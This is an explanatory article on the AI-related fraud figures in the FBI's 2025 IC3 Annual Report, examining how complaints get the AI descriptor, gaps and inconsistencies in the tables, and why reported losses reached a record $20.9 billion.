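# AI-related fraud in the FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report

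## What is the FBI's internet crime report, and what was new in the 2025 edition?

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) released on April 6, 2026, covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the office that collects reports of internet crime from the public. It was the first in about 25 years of annual reports to count complaints that referred to artificial intelligence (AI). IC3 received 22,364 of these complaints in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. Based on the report's totals, they made up about 2.2% of the year's record 1,008,597 complaints and about 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in losses.

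The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it refers to AI. The figures therefore measure how often AI came up in complaints, which is only a rough guide to how often criminals used it.

### The Internet Crime Complaint Center

IC3 began work in May 2000 as the Internet Fraud Complaint Center. According to its *About Us* page, it took its present name in October 2003 to avoid having to separate internet fraud from overlapping crimes such as hacking, extortion and theft of trade secrets. An archived IC3 page describes the center as a partnership between the FBI and the National White Collar Crime Center, a nonprofit that supports police work on economic crime. IC3's current home page lists only the FBI as its operator.

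In 2001, its first full year, the center logged 49,711 complaints with $17.8 million in losses. The Pahrump Valley Times reported that most of them concerned online auctions, undelivered goods, and the "West African letter", in which a supposed prince or princess offers to share a fortune. The center took seven years to receive its first million complaints. It received its three millionth in May 2014, according to IC3's *The Internet Crime Complaint Center Receives 3 Millionth Complaint* (2014). The total now exceeds 10 million, and the center receives almost 3,000 complaints a day.

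Anyone who believes that an internet-related crime has affected them may file a complaint, according to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. People outside the United States may also file, as may someone acting for another person. In 2025 complaints came from more than 200 countries, with the most from the United States, followed by Canada, India and Japan. The online form asks for the complainant's contact details, the amount lost, the accounts that received the money, whatever the complainant knows about the criminal, and a written account of what happened. Complainants must confirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge, and a false statement can lead to a fine or prison. Even so, complaints are unproven allegations.

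The form accepts no attachments. IC3 asks people to keep their receipts, emails and chat transcripts in case an investigator wants them later. An analyst who reads about a suspicious video call has the complainant's description, and perhaps some pasted text, but no recording.

IC3 analysts review and research complaints and pass information to law enforcement and partner agencies where they think it appropriate. IC3 does not investigate crimes itself. The agency that receives the information decides whether to open a case, and IC3 cannot update complainants on the case's progress. IC3 staff sometimes also contact banks to try to freeze a fraudulent transfer.

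Few complaints get a direct answer, so much of their value lies in what the FBI can learn from them together. Analysts can connect complaints that describe the same criminals and track how schemes change. In the opening letter of the 2024 edition, the FBI wrote that it originally meant IC3 to serve law enforcement, and that the center had since become the main place for the public to report internet crime. The FBI publishes the annual report as part of this public role, to make people aware of current schemes and so prevent some of them. It says the success of these efforts is "directly related to the quality of the data" that the public submits.

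### How the report sorts complaints

IC3 assigns each complaint a single category, called a *crime type*, such as investment fraud, extortion or identity theft. The 2025 report has 26 crime types, from phishing/spoofing, with 191,561 complaints, to charity fraud, with 662. They include "Other", for complaints that fit no other type.

A *descriptor* is an extra label for the tool or medium of a crime. IC3 can add one only after someone has selected a crime type, and it uses descriptors only for tracking. The 2025 edition has three: AI Related, Cryptocurrency and Crimes Against Children. A complaint can have more than one descriptor, and more than 7,600 of the AI-related complaints also have the Cryptocurrency descriptor.

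*Adjusted loss* is the loss IC3 records for a complaint after an analyst has reviewed it. IC3 converts foreign currencies into dollars where it can, and tries to count a loss only once when the same person files more than one complaint.

Suppose a man sees a fake video of a famous investor, sends $40,000 in bitcoin to the trading site it promotes, and reports all of this to IC3. The crime type is investment fraud. His complaint also qualifies for the Cryptocurrency descriptor and, if he mentions AI, the AI Related descriptor. If he thinks the video is real and describes it that way, his complaint won't qualify as AI Related, even though the crime is the same.

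### The FBI's earlier warnings about AI

The FBI had been warning the public about these techniques for more than a year before it published a count. On December 3, 2024, it issued *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud*, a notice about generative AI, which learns from examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. The notice's main argument was that generative AI reduces the time and effort criminals must spend on each target and corrects human errors that might otherwise reveal the fraud.

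The notice first described how criminals use text generators such as ChatGPT to send believable messages to more people, fill fake investment websites with content, and translate into English without the grammatical mistakes that used to make American readers suspicious. Criminals also use image generators to make profile photos of people who do not exist, fake driver's licenses and police credentials, and pornographic pictures of real people for blackmail.

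The notice then described "vocal cloning", now more often called voice cloning, which uses a recording of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. A criminal can generate a short clip in a relative's voice to beg for emergency money, or imitate a customer's voice to get into a bank account. With AI-generated video, criminals can also pose as a company executive or a police officer in a live video chat.

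A *deepfake* is a fake video or image of a real person made in this way, and the term also covers cloned voices. ABA Foundation's *Deepfake Media Scams* (2025), an infographic produced with the FBI by the American Bankers Association's charitable arm, defines deepfakes as images, video or audio that AI has generated or manipulated. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA Foundation, FBI release infographic on deepfake scams* (2025) is dated September 3, while the FBI lists the release under September 4.

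The FBI issued related notices before and after the infographic. In May 2025 it warned that criminals had been posing as senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages to win people's trust and then get into their accounts. In July it issued a notice about fraudulent investment clubs on social media. The FBI later said that criminals use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and executives in this scheme. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025), published in December, describes criminals who alter photos from social media and send them to a family as "proof" that they are holding a relative for ransom. Two weeks later the FBI reported that criminals were still impersonating officials.

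These warnings explained methods well but gave the public no idea of scale. The December 2024 notice offered examples and advice, such as agreeing on a secret word with family members, but no figures for victims or losses. The infographic cited more than 4.2 million fraud reports to the FBI since 2020 and $50.5 billion in losses, but neither number was specific to deepfakes. The dollar figure is the sum of the yearly losses IC3 lists on its home page for all types of internet crime from 2020 to 2024.

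The FBI's advice also shows why AI-related fraud would be difficult to count. If a count relies on people mentioning AI, they often have to have noticed it first. In 2024 the FBI told people to look for distorted hands, odd shadows and unnatural movements. It repeated those tips in May 2025, but added that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical" and that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

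### The section on artificial intelligence

The new section of the 2025 report is only a few pages long. It opens by briefly describing AI as a tool with legitimate and criminal uses. The FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, but says the technology is now widely available, produces convincing material, and can generate fake profiles and personalized conversations in bulk.

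The report then gives four example schemes under the cautiously worded title "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams". The FBI describes each technique and gives a loss figure for the corresponding crime type.

| Crime type | The FBI's example of AI use | AI-related complaints | Adjusted losses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | Chat generators that run thousands of different conversations; fake endorsements by celebrities and executives | 4,356 | $632,041,188 |
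| Business email compromise (BEC) | Emails in the style of a chief executive; cloned voices that ask for a wire transfer | 135 | $30,256,592 |
| Confidence/romance fraud | Fake profiles and chat scripts; cloned voices of relatives in distress | 626 | $19,041,653 |
| Employment fraud | Altered or cloned voices in online job interviews | 691 | $12,550,185 |

BEC is fraud in which a criminal breaks into or imitates a business contact's account to get someone to send a payment. Confidence/romance fraud exploits a supposed family, friendly or romantic relationship. IC3 includes the "grandparent scam" in this category, in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. The four examples account for about $694 million, or 78% of all AI-related losses, and investment fraud alone accounts for 71% (shares calculated from the FBI's figures). The techniques in the table are illustrations, and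 the FBI does not say how many complaints in each row involved them.

The section ends with two tables that break down AI-related complaints and losses across all 26 crime types. The rows total 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, so 8,868 complaints and roughly $95 million of the losses in the headline figures have no crime type in the tables.

The definition requires only a reference to AI, so the heading on the FBI's tables, "AI References", is more accurate than the section's title, "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime". The title suggests that criminals used AI in each of the 22,364 cases.

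### How the press described the change

The law firm Alston & Bird gives the release date as April 6, 2026. Much of the news coverage is dated April 7, and some of it misdescribed what the FBI had added. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* said the bureau had broken out AI-related complaints "as a separate category". The headline of KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) treated the whole $893 million as money stolen in such scams. The FBI's own announcement, which appears in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, made the more modest claim that this was the first IC3 report with "a section on artificial intelligence".

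A complaint with the AI Related descriptor keeps its ordinary crime type, because the report has no new category for AI fraud. The $632 million in AI-related investment losses is therefore already part of the $8.6 billion that the FBI reports for all investment fraud. Adding the AI figure to the totals for the crime types would count the same money twice.

Some of the complaints do not concern fraud. IC3 also attached the descriptor to 763 complaints of harassment or stalking, 1,204 of personal data breaches, 95 of threats of violence and 42 of malware (software that damages or takes over a computer). Many of the people who filed these lost little or no money; the 95 complaints about threats have combined losses of $9,576. Such complaints add almost nothing to the $893 million in losses, but they raise the count of 22,364, so that figure is too broad to serve as a count of AI scams.

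The 2025 edition added a new crime type, charity fraud, with $7.9 million in losses. The FBI also moved Crimes Against Children to the descriptors. Its comparison tables list that category among the crime types for 2023 and 2024.

The 2025 report's AI-related figures are a first count, so they cannot show growth. IC3 did not record the AI-related descriptor in 2023 or 2024, and asterisks replace the figures for those years in the report's three-year comparison for complainants over 60. Alston & Bird nevertheless wrote that the report documents "the growing use of AI by cybercriminals". Criminals may well be using AI more, as the FBI's repeated warnings suggest.

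## How does a complaint come to be counted as AI-related?

After someone files a complaint, an IC3 analyst may review it, giving it one crime type and an adjusted loss. IC3 can then add a descriptor, such as AI Related. The FBI describes this procedure in two appendices to the 2025 report, which give only one criterion for the AI Related descriptor: "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)."

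That line does not specify who used the AI, what they used it for, or whether anyone checked. "Information reported" also covers more than the victim's own words, because people can paste emails and other text into the form. A reference to AI may therefore come from the criminal's sales pitch as easily as from the victim's suspicions.

### What the form asks

The FBI's online complaint form has seven steps and no visible question about AI, so a complaint mentions AI only if the complainant thinks to type a reference to it or happens to paste one in. Cryptocurrency has several fields of its own. Complainants can choose it from a list of payment types, then enter the kind of coin, the wallet addresses, the transaction ID and the location of any cryptocurrency ATM they used. The test for the Cryptocurrency descriptor is much like the one for AI and requires only "some reference to virtual currency",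 so a person who paid in bitcoin meets it just by filling in the payment section.

The form also seems not to have asked about AI while people were filing the 2025 complaints. In September 2025, IC3's list of requested details had no item on AI. The Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a February guide from the National Elder Fraud Hotline, goes through the same seven steps and does not mention AI either.

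The guide's advice may lower the count. According to the guide, the most important details are the transactions and the scammer's contact information, and a long account of the scam "narrative" is not helpful. That is sensible advice for tracing money, but the narrative is where a victim would mention that a voice sounded artificial or that a face in a video moved strangely. The description box holds 3,500 characters, or around 600 words, and a victim of a months-long investment scam could easily fill it without mentioning the technology.

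The FBI does not ask for this information even when it warns people about AI. In July 2026 it described scammers who had posted AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader to send people to a fake IC3 website. In that warning, the FBI listed what victims should put in a complaint, including the fake profile's name, the payments and how the contact began, but did not ask whether they thought AI was involved.

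The form also affects how many complaints one crime produces. It has room for ten transactions, and the Department of Justice tells victims with more to file another complaint or list the rest in the description. Nobody can amend or cancel a complaint after filing it. A victim who files in May and learns in June that the voice he heard was cloned has to file again to say so, and only his second complaint will mention AI. IC3 tries to count his loss once, but the FBI does not explain which complaint it counts the loss under. If it uses the first, the loss will be missing from the AI total.

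### What the analysts add

IC3 tells complainants, "Please be assured that your complaint will be reviewed," but in the annual report's appendix the FBI says only that analysts review complaints "as appropriate". The FBI does not say how many of the year's complaints an analyst read.

Complainants describe what happened, and IC3 analysts then choose the crime type. In its July 2026 warning about a fake IC3 site, the FBI pointed out that the site's single page asks for a "scam type," unlike the real form. A mixed crime, such as a fake romance that leads to a fake investment, goes under only one type. The crime type and the loss can both change as analysts or investigators learn more.

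The FBI has not explained how IC3 finds references to AI. Analysts might add the descriptor as they read complaints, or software might search every complaint for certain words. If software does the search, the choice of words could greatly change the count. "Deepfake" and "ChatGPT" are obvious candidates, but "bot", "cloned voice" and "fake video" are less clear. A search for "AI" might also pick up complaints that mention a web address ending in ".ai" or a victim asking an AI chatbot whether a trading site was genuine.

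The FBI's wording does not make clear how a complaint comes to be counted as AI-related. In the section on AI, the FBI attributes the romance losses to scams "with a likely AI-nexus" and the investment losses to complaints "with a reported AI-nexus". For business email compromise, it writes "scams involving AI". "Likely" suggests an analyst made a judgment, while "reported" suggests IC3 took the complainant's word. But all these figures come from the same tables and, as far as the appendix shows, depend on the same one-line test.

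The procedure confirms only that a complaint mentions AI, but some readers have taken the label to mean much more. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, for example, described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud".

### Four invented complaints

The four invented complaints below show the difference between a complaint mentioning AI and a criminal using it. Suppose that IC3 applies its definition literally and that the reader knows what the criminal did, which an analyst usually would not.

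Suppose a woman gets a call in her grandson's voice asking for $8,000 in bail money. She hangs up, phones her grandson, and learns that he has not been arrested. She correctly tells IC3 that someone used AI to copy his voice. The crime type is confidence/romance fraud, and the AI Related descriptor also applies. The complaint adds one to the count of AI-related complaints but nothing to the losses, because its adjusted loss is zero. If she had written only that the caller "sounded just like him", the complaint would not mention AI and the FBI would not count it as AI-related.

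A bookkeeper at a roofing company receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. A criminal gave a chatbot the supplier's old messages and had it write this one in the same style. The bookkeeper pays $60,000 and discovers the fraud three weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money. She has no reason to suspect AI, because the email read like all the others. IC3 records her complaint as business email compromise with a $60,000 loss, without the AI descriptor. This is a false negative, because the criminal used AI but the complaint isn't counted as AI-related.

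A man puts $25,000 into a website that advertises an "AI trading bot" earning 2% a day. The bot does not exist, and two people answer customers' messages by hand, one of whom also types in the profits that appear on the screen. The man repeats the site's description of the bot in his complaint, so IC3 labels the complaint investment fraud and AI Related. IC3 has followed its rule, since the complaint refers to AI, though only as a lure for investors. But it would be a mistake to describe the $25,000 as money that criminals stole by using AI.

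A complaint can meet the FBI's definition of AI-related even if the scammer didn't use AI. For example, a woman might lose $3,000 to a caller who claims to be from her computer's support line. He is a person in a call center, but he reads his script in such a flat voice that she is convinced he is a machine. If she says so in her complaint, IC3 records tech support fraud, a $3,000 loss and the AI descriptor. IC3 probably won't correct this false positive, because it has no recording of the call to check.

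| Invented complaint | Did the criminal use AI? | Does it get the AI descriptor? | Loss added to the AI total | As a measure of AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Cloned voice that the victim recognized as fake | Yes | Yes | $0 | Correct |
| AI-written email that nobody suspected | Yes | No | $0 | Missed |
| "AI trading bot" with no AI | No | Yes | $25,000 | Wrongly included |
| Human caller mistaken for AI | No | Yes | $3,000 | Wrongly included |

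The FBI would count three of these complaints as AI-related. Criminals used AI in two, and only the teacher's complaint belongs to both groups. The FBI's total for AI-related losses would be $28,000, none of it stolen with AI, and would omit the $60,000 that criminals did steal with AI. Wrongly included and wrongly omitted complaints can roughly cancel out in a count, but losses vary so widely that a few large mistakes can distort the total.

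The examples show only what the rule permits. Estimating how often each error happens would require evidence from outside IC3, such as victim surveys.

Another FBI database shows that labels of this kind can be unreliable even with detailed instructions. The National Academies' *Cybercrime Classification and Measurement* (2025) examined the National Incident-Based Reporting System, which collects crime records from police agencies. Police can mark a crime as cyber-related by recording that the offender was suspected of using computer equipment or by giving "cyberspace" as the location. In the 2022 data, 121,439 records had the cyberspace location and 115,484 were marked for suspected computer use, but only 34,869 had both.

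The panel found some useful signal in the two labels "but also considerable noise". Police had recorded cyberspace as the location of rapes and physical assaults, which the system's technical rules do not allow. The computer flag shares a field with the offender's suspected use of alcohol or drugs, and the only examples in the latest manual involve people who texted while driving. Police have a manual meant to explain these labels, whereas the FBI has published only a single line on AI Related.

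### Complaints with no crime type

The FBI's rule is that a descriptor comes after a crime type, so every AI-related complaint should have a crime type. But the AI tables list no crime type for 8,868 of these complaints, or 40%.

Some of this gap is normal, since 24% of all complaints in the 2025 report have no crime type. The share was the same in 2024, when IC3 received 859,532 complaints, according to HSToday, and the crime types added up to 651,865. But the gap is unusually large for AI-related complaints, as the following calculations from the FBI's tables show.

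| Group of 2025 complaints | Total | Without a crime type | Share of complaints | Losses without a crime type | Share of losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complainants aged 17 or younger | 13,168 | 537 | 4% | $500 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cryptocurrency | 181,565 | 17,340 | 10% | $165.4 million | 1.5% |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 240,145 | 24% | About $582 million | 2.8% |
| AI Related | 22,364 | 8,868 | 40% | $94.8 million | 10.6% |

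IC3 has an "Other" category for complaints that are hard to classify, so difficulty alone does not explain why some complaints have no crime type. Most of these complaints seem to involve little money. Across the whole report, their average loss is about $2,400, compared with about $26,400 for complaints with a crime type. Complaints from minors almost always have a crime type, even though their losses are small. This pattern, like the phrase "as appropriate", would be consistent with analysts giving priority to large losses and to children, and leaving many other complaints unsorted.

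A text search could explain why the gap is so much wider for AI, because software that checked every complaint for references to AI would label many that no analyst had sorted. That would be a reasonable way to count mentions of AI, but it would break the rule in the FBI's appendix. IC3 may instead use unpublished crime types internally, or analysts may have removed crime types after adding the descriptor. The FBI acknowledges that crime types can change but does not mention the gap.

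According to the appendix, analysts assign the crime type and the adjusted loss in the same review. Yet the FBI calls the full $893 million "adjusted losses", including $94.8 million from complaints with no published crime type. Either analysts reviewed those losses without classifying the crimes, or the total includes amounts that complainants entered themselves.

The gap also affects any percentage based on the tables. Investment fraud makes up 19% of all AI-related complaints, but 32% of those with a crime type. For losses, the shares are 71% and 79%. The lower figures are right only if none of the unclassified complaints concern investments, which is unlikely. The higher ones are right only if the unclassified complaints resemble the rest, and their much lower average loss suggests that they do not.

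### Two figures for the same overlap

The report also gives two different totals for complaints that have both the AI Related and Cryptocurrency descriptors, although the totals should match. Its AI tables list 7,623 complaints with losses of $658.7 million, while its cryptocurrency tables list 8,712 complaints with losses of $741.6 million, a difference of 1,089 complaints and $82.9 million.

The FBI may have compiled the tables at different times. It warns that its statistics are an assessment at one point in time and may change, and small changes do appear elsewhere in the report. One table for people over 60 lists 349 complaints about threats of violence and 21,333 about tech support, while another lists 348 and 21,334. In the second table, losses from threats are $149,200 lower and losses from tech support are $149,200 higher. It looks as if an analyst moved one complaint from one crime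 type to the other between the two tables.

A change of 1,089 complaints is much harder to explain this way. The totals are the same throughout the report, at 22,364 AI-related complaints and 181,565 cryptocurrency complaints. If IC3 had added or removed a thousand labels between the two tables, at least one of those totals would probably have changed.

The missing crime types are a better explanation. The AI tables may include only complaints that have a crime type, while the cryptocurrency tables include every complaint with both descriptors. The extra 1,089 complaints and $82.9 million in losses would then fit within the 8,868 AI-related complaints without a crime type and their $94.8 million in losses. The other 7,779 unclassified complaints would average only about $1,500 in losses, which is close to what one would expect from complaints that analysts had passed over.

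But this would make the 1,089 complaints very unusual. Their average loss would be about $76,000, and they would account for half the losses in the 17,340 cryptocurrency complaints without a crime type. Analysts classified 90% of cryptocurrency complaints, so it would be odd for them to leave cases with such large losses unclassified. A few very large claims, perhaps including some that nobody had yet checked, could explain the high average. The FBI does not explain the difference, so anyone who cites the overlap should say which table the figure comes from.

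### The increase after July

In December 2025, before publishing the annual report, the FBI warned about holiday scams and said that AI "accounted for more than 9,000 complaints" across all types of scams in the first seven months of the year. South Arkansas Reckoning's *FBI Warns of Cyber Scams During Holiday Season* quotes the warning at length, and ConsumerAffairs reported the same figure for the same period.

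Subtracting 9,000 from the year's total leaves about 13,400 complaints for August to December. The monthly rate would then have slightly more than doubled, from about 1,290 to about 2,670. Because the FBI said "more than 9,000", the true increase could be somewhat smaller. If the January to July figure was 9,900, for example, the monthly rate rose by about 76%.

Criminals may have started using AI much more during the year. The tools were becoming cheaper and more convincing, and the FBI issued several warnings about new uses of them. General growth in complaints probably explains only a little of the increase, since IC3's total for the year was 17% higher than in 2024. But the FBI does not publish monthly totals, so outsiders cannot calculate whether AI's share of complaints rose after July.

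Victims may also have become more likely to mention AI. People who saw the FBI's deepfake infographic in September would have been quicker to suspect AI and say so in a complaint. The December warnings could have affected only the last few weeks of the year. Greater awareness would mean fewer cases like the bookkeeper's, where the victim suspects nothing, but it could also mean more like that of the woman who mistook a human caller for a machine. Either effect could raise the count even if criminals did nothing differently.

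Changes in labeling could have produced the whole increase. The FBI has not said when in 2025 IC3 began using the AI descriptor, or whether staff went back to label complaints from earlier in the year. If staff found another 4,000 or so from January to July while preparing the annual report, the seven-month figure would rise to about 13,000, and the monthly rate would be the same all year.

The published figures do not rule out even a fall in the rate, though there is no particular reason to think one happened. If the FBI followed its own rule in December and counted only complaints with a crime type, the comparable figure for the full year is 13,496. That would leave at most about 4,500 complaints for August to December, or 900 a month, 30% below the earlier rate.

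Real growth and greater awareness both seem likely to have contributed to the increase. The doubling is still too uncertain to use as a growth rate, because it comes from subtracting one figure from another, and IC3 may not have produced the two in the same way. A monthly series compiled with one method would show whether the increase was gradual or began suddenly with a new way of labeling.

There is no earlier count of AI-related complaints, so the 2025 figure can't show an annual trend. The FBI could establish one by searching old complaints for references to AI or by waiting for the 2026 figures. The 2025 and 2026 counts will be comparable only if IC3 keeps the same definition and looks for references in the same way. If it adds a question about AI to the complaint form, the count will probably jump even if AI-related fraud hasn't increased.

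## Why did reported losses reach a record $20.9 billion?

Investment fraud and four other kinds of fraud account for most of the increase in losses in 2025. Losses rose by about $4.3 billion, or 26%, from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.877 billion. Complaints rose 17%, to just over a million. Complaints that refer to AI can account for at most about a fifth of the increase in losses.

A new record is normal for IC3 because reported losses have risen every year since 2020. They grew faster in 2021 and 2022 than in 2025. The changes below are calculated from the FBI's rounded totals.

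| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Reported losses have grown by almost 400% since 2020, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*. Complaints grew by only 27% over the same period, so most of the increase came from a higher average loss, which rose from about $5,300 to $20,699 per complaint. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reported that losses rose by a third in 2024 even though complaints fell from about 880,000 to 860,000.

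In 2025, by contrast, the average loss rose by only 7%, and the larger number of complaints accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in total losses.

The total also includes almost $1.6 billion in losses from complainants in other countries, although *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, described the full $20.9 billion as losses that Americans reported.

### The crimes behind the increase

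The five crime types with the largest increases together added $3.67 billion in losses, about 86% of the overall rise. Investment fraud alone added almost half.

| Crime type | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 | Increase | Change in losses | Change in complaints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Investment fraud | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion | $2.08 billion | +32% | +52% |
| Tech/customer support fraud | $1.46 billion | $2.13 billion | $670 million | +46% | +33% |
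| Government impersonation | $406 million | $798 million | $392 million | +97% | +87% |
| Business email compromise | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion | $276 million | +10% | +16% |
| Confidence/romance fraud | $672 million | $929 million | $257 million | +38% | +29% |

Losses from investment fraud rose more slowly than complaints, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. The average also fell for business email compromise. It rose in the other three categories, but by less than 10% in each.

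Losses from some types of crime fell in 2025. Losses from non-payment and non-delivery, in which a buyer doesn't pay or a seller doesn't deliver, fell by $282 million. These losses had more than doubled to $785 million in 2024, even though complaints dropped slightly. A few very large claims that year could explain both the rise and the later fall. Losses from personal data breaches fell by $138 million.

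The FBI's total for cyber-enabled fraud, which covers fraud committed using the internet or other technology, rose from $13.7 billion to $17.7 billion. This rise accounts for more than 90% of the overall increase in losses. Ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays, added only about $20 million, though the FBI warns that its ransomware figures leave out lost business and repair costs.

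Investment fraud, business email compromise and tech support fraud made up 14% of complaints in 2025 but 66% of losses. Phishing/spoofing, in which criminals send messages that seem to come from a real company to get passwords or other information, was the most common crime type, followed by extortion. Together, these two made up 28% of complaints but only 1.6% of losses, with an average loss of about $1,200.

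Phishing may still contribute to some of the larger losses. A criminal can steal a password with a fake email and use it months later to redirect a company's payment. IC3 could then record the whole loss as business email compromise.

### What the average loss hides

The FBI calculated its average loss of $20,699 by dividing total losses by all complaints, including those with no loss. According to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, only 256,256 complaints that year, or 30%, involved an actual loss. The average for those complaints was about $65,000, more than three times the published average of $19,372. Axios wrote that the "average victim" had lost $19,372, which was too low for people who lost money and too high for most people who complained. The 2025 edition omits the number of complaints with a loss, so readers cannot repeat the calculation for that year.

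Suppose ten people file complaints. Seven lost nothing, two lost $2,000 each, and one lost $203,000. The average loss is $20,700, almost exactly the FBI's average for 2025, but none of the ten lost anything close to that amount. The *median*, the middle loss when all ten are ranked, is zero. The median for all complaints in 2024 was also zero, since more than half had no loss.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, received about a million complaints about impostor scams in 2025, with $3.5 billion in losses (Quartz, 2026). About four in five of those who complained had lost nothing. Among the rest, the median loss was $700, but the average works out to about $17,500 because some victims lost more than $1 million.

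Investment losses probably follow a similar pattern. People who complained to the consumer site Fraud.org about cryptocurrency and investment schemes lost a median of $30,000, according to its *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*. IC3's average loss for investment fraud is about four times as high. The two groups of complainants differ, but a few very large losses would produce a gap like this.

A single crime can noticeably change the FBI's figures. The Justice Department alleges that on August 18, 2024, conspirators tricked one person in Washington, D.C., out of more than 4,100 bitcoin, then worth over $230 million. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Party's over for crypto scammers who went on a spending spree* (2026), a 22-year-old man from Singapore was expected to plead guilty in September 2026 to organizing the theft.

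This theft seems to appear in the 2024 report, where 267 complainants over 60 in Washington reported combined losses of $251.5 million. In 2025 the number of complainants in this group rose to 382, but their losses fell to $10.1 million. The FBI does not identify complainants, so the connection is an inference. If it is correct, one victim accounted for about 1.4% of all losses reported to IC3 in 2024.

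The FBI's 2025 tables list $545.9 million in cryptocurrency losses for Oregon but only $193.2 million in total losses. The total should include cryptocurrency losses, so at least one figure seems to be wrong. The difference of more than $350 million is larger than the national increase in losses from business email compromise.

### More crime, larger losses or more reporting?

Reported losses can rise when criminals defraud more people or take more from each victim, or when more victims file complaints. The FBI's figures separate the number of complaints from the average loss, but they don't show whether an increase in complaints came from more crime or from victims becoming more likely to report it.

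Reported losses rose in 2025 mainly because people filed more complaints of cyber-enabled fraud. The number of these complaints rose 36%, while the average loss per fraud complaint fell slightly, from about $41,000 to $39,100. The average loss across all complaints still rose, because fraud costs victims far more than most other reported crimes and grew from 38% of complaints in 2024 to 45% in 2025.

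The average loss can stay stable while very large losses increase, if small ones increase too. By the FBI's count, the number of complainants over 60 who lost more than $100,000 rose from about 7,500 in 2024 to 12,444 in 2025. This increase may partly reflect better records of people's ages, but the FTC found a similar trend.

The FTC's fraud reports rose 15% in 2025, from 2.6 million to 3 million, and losses rose 27%, from $12.5 billion to $15.9 billion. Both growth rates are very close to IC3's. In March 2026, Lois Greisman of the FTC presented the agency's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) to Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She partly attributed the rise in losses to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to the Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

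That similarity makes a change in IC3's own procedures less likely as the main cause. But the FTC's figures are not independent evidence of more crime, because they also depend on people reporting it. The FTC's database combines reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, and AARP notes that its data overlap with the FBI's.

Victims may well have become more willing to report fraud. The Spokesman-Review wrote that consumer watchdogs had seen this in recent years and suggested that people feel less alone as fraud spreads. If people with small losses are now more likely to report them, that would help explain why the average investment loss fell. The average would also fall if criminals approached more people and took less from each.

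The number of complaints is also a poor guide to the amount of crime because it can change abruptly for reasons the FBI does not explain. IC3 listed 102,692 complaints from the United Kingdom in 2024, about 15 times as many as from Canada, the next country on the list, but only 4,106 in 2025. Complaints from US states and territories rose by about 32%, almost twice the increase in complaints overall. If IC3 wrongly listed some American complaints under the United Kingdom in 2024, the real US increase was smaller than 32%.

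State complaint counts show similar swings. Complaints rose 57% in Texas and 21% in California. They fell 12% in Indiana, where losses rose 86%, and by more than half in Alaska, where losses rose 52%. Complaints with little or no loss probably account for much of this variation, so changes in their number can hide trends in serious fraud.

The FBI mentions a correction for duplicate losses in its 2025 report but not in its 2024 report. If the correction was new in 2025, the reported increase from 2024 would have been larger without it.

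Some of the losses reported in 2025 may have happened in earlier years. IC3 received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams, in which criminals offer to get back victims' lost cryptocurrency. The FBI says the $1.4 billion in losses from these complaints may include money lost in the original scams. For example, someone who lost $200,000 in 2023 and another $5,000 to a fake recovery firm in 2025 could add $205,000 to the 2025 total if they first contacted IC3 after the second scam.

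The complaint data support the conclusion that many more people reported fraud in 2025, and that the typical loss did not change enough to explain the record. They cannot show how much of the increase in reports came from more fraud and how much from a greater tendency to report it. A survey that asked a random sample of people about fraud, including fraud they had never reported, could separate the two.

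### How much of the increase involved AI?

AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints but 4.3% of losses, because their average loss of about $39,900 was nearly twice the overall average. Investment fraud, where losses are high with or without AI, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but 7% of all complaints, so the higher average does not show that using AI doubles what a criminal can steal.

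The gap is much smaller when investment fraud is treated separately. The average loss in AI-related investment complaints was about $145,000, compared with $117,000 in other investment complaints. For all other complaints, the averages were about $14,500 with AI mentioned and $13,000 without. The remaining differences could have many causes. For example, people who lose more money may write longer complaints and so be more likely to mention AI.

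AI-related complaints cannot explain most of the increase. Even if AI-related losses had risen from zero in 2024 to $893 million in 2025, about $3.4 billion of the increase would still have come from complaints with no reference to AI. Criminals were already using AI in 2024, so AI-related complaints probably explain less than a fifth of the increase.

AI could have contributed more without victims noticing. For it to explain the whole increase, unlabeled losses from AI-enabled fraud would need to have grown by at least $3.4 billion in one year, almost four times the total that IC3 labeled as AI-related. The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and says the difference shows that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". But the same difference would exist if criminals had not used AI in most of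 those cases.

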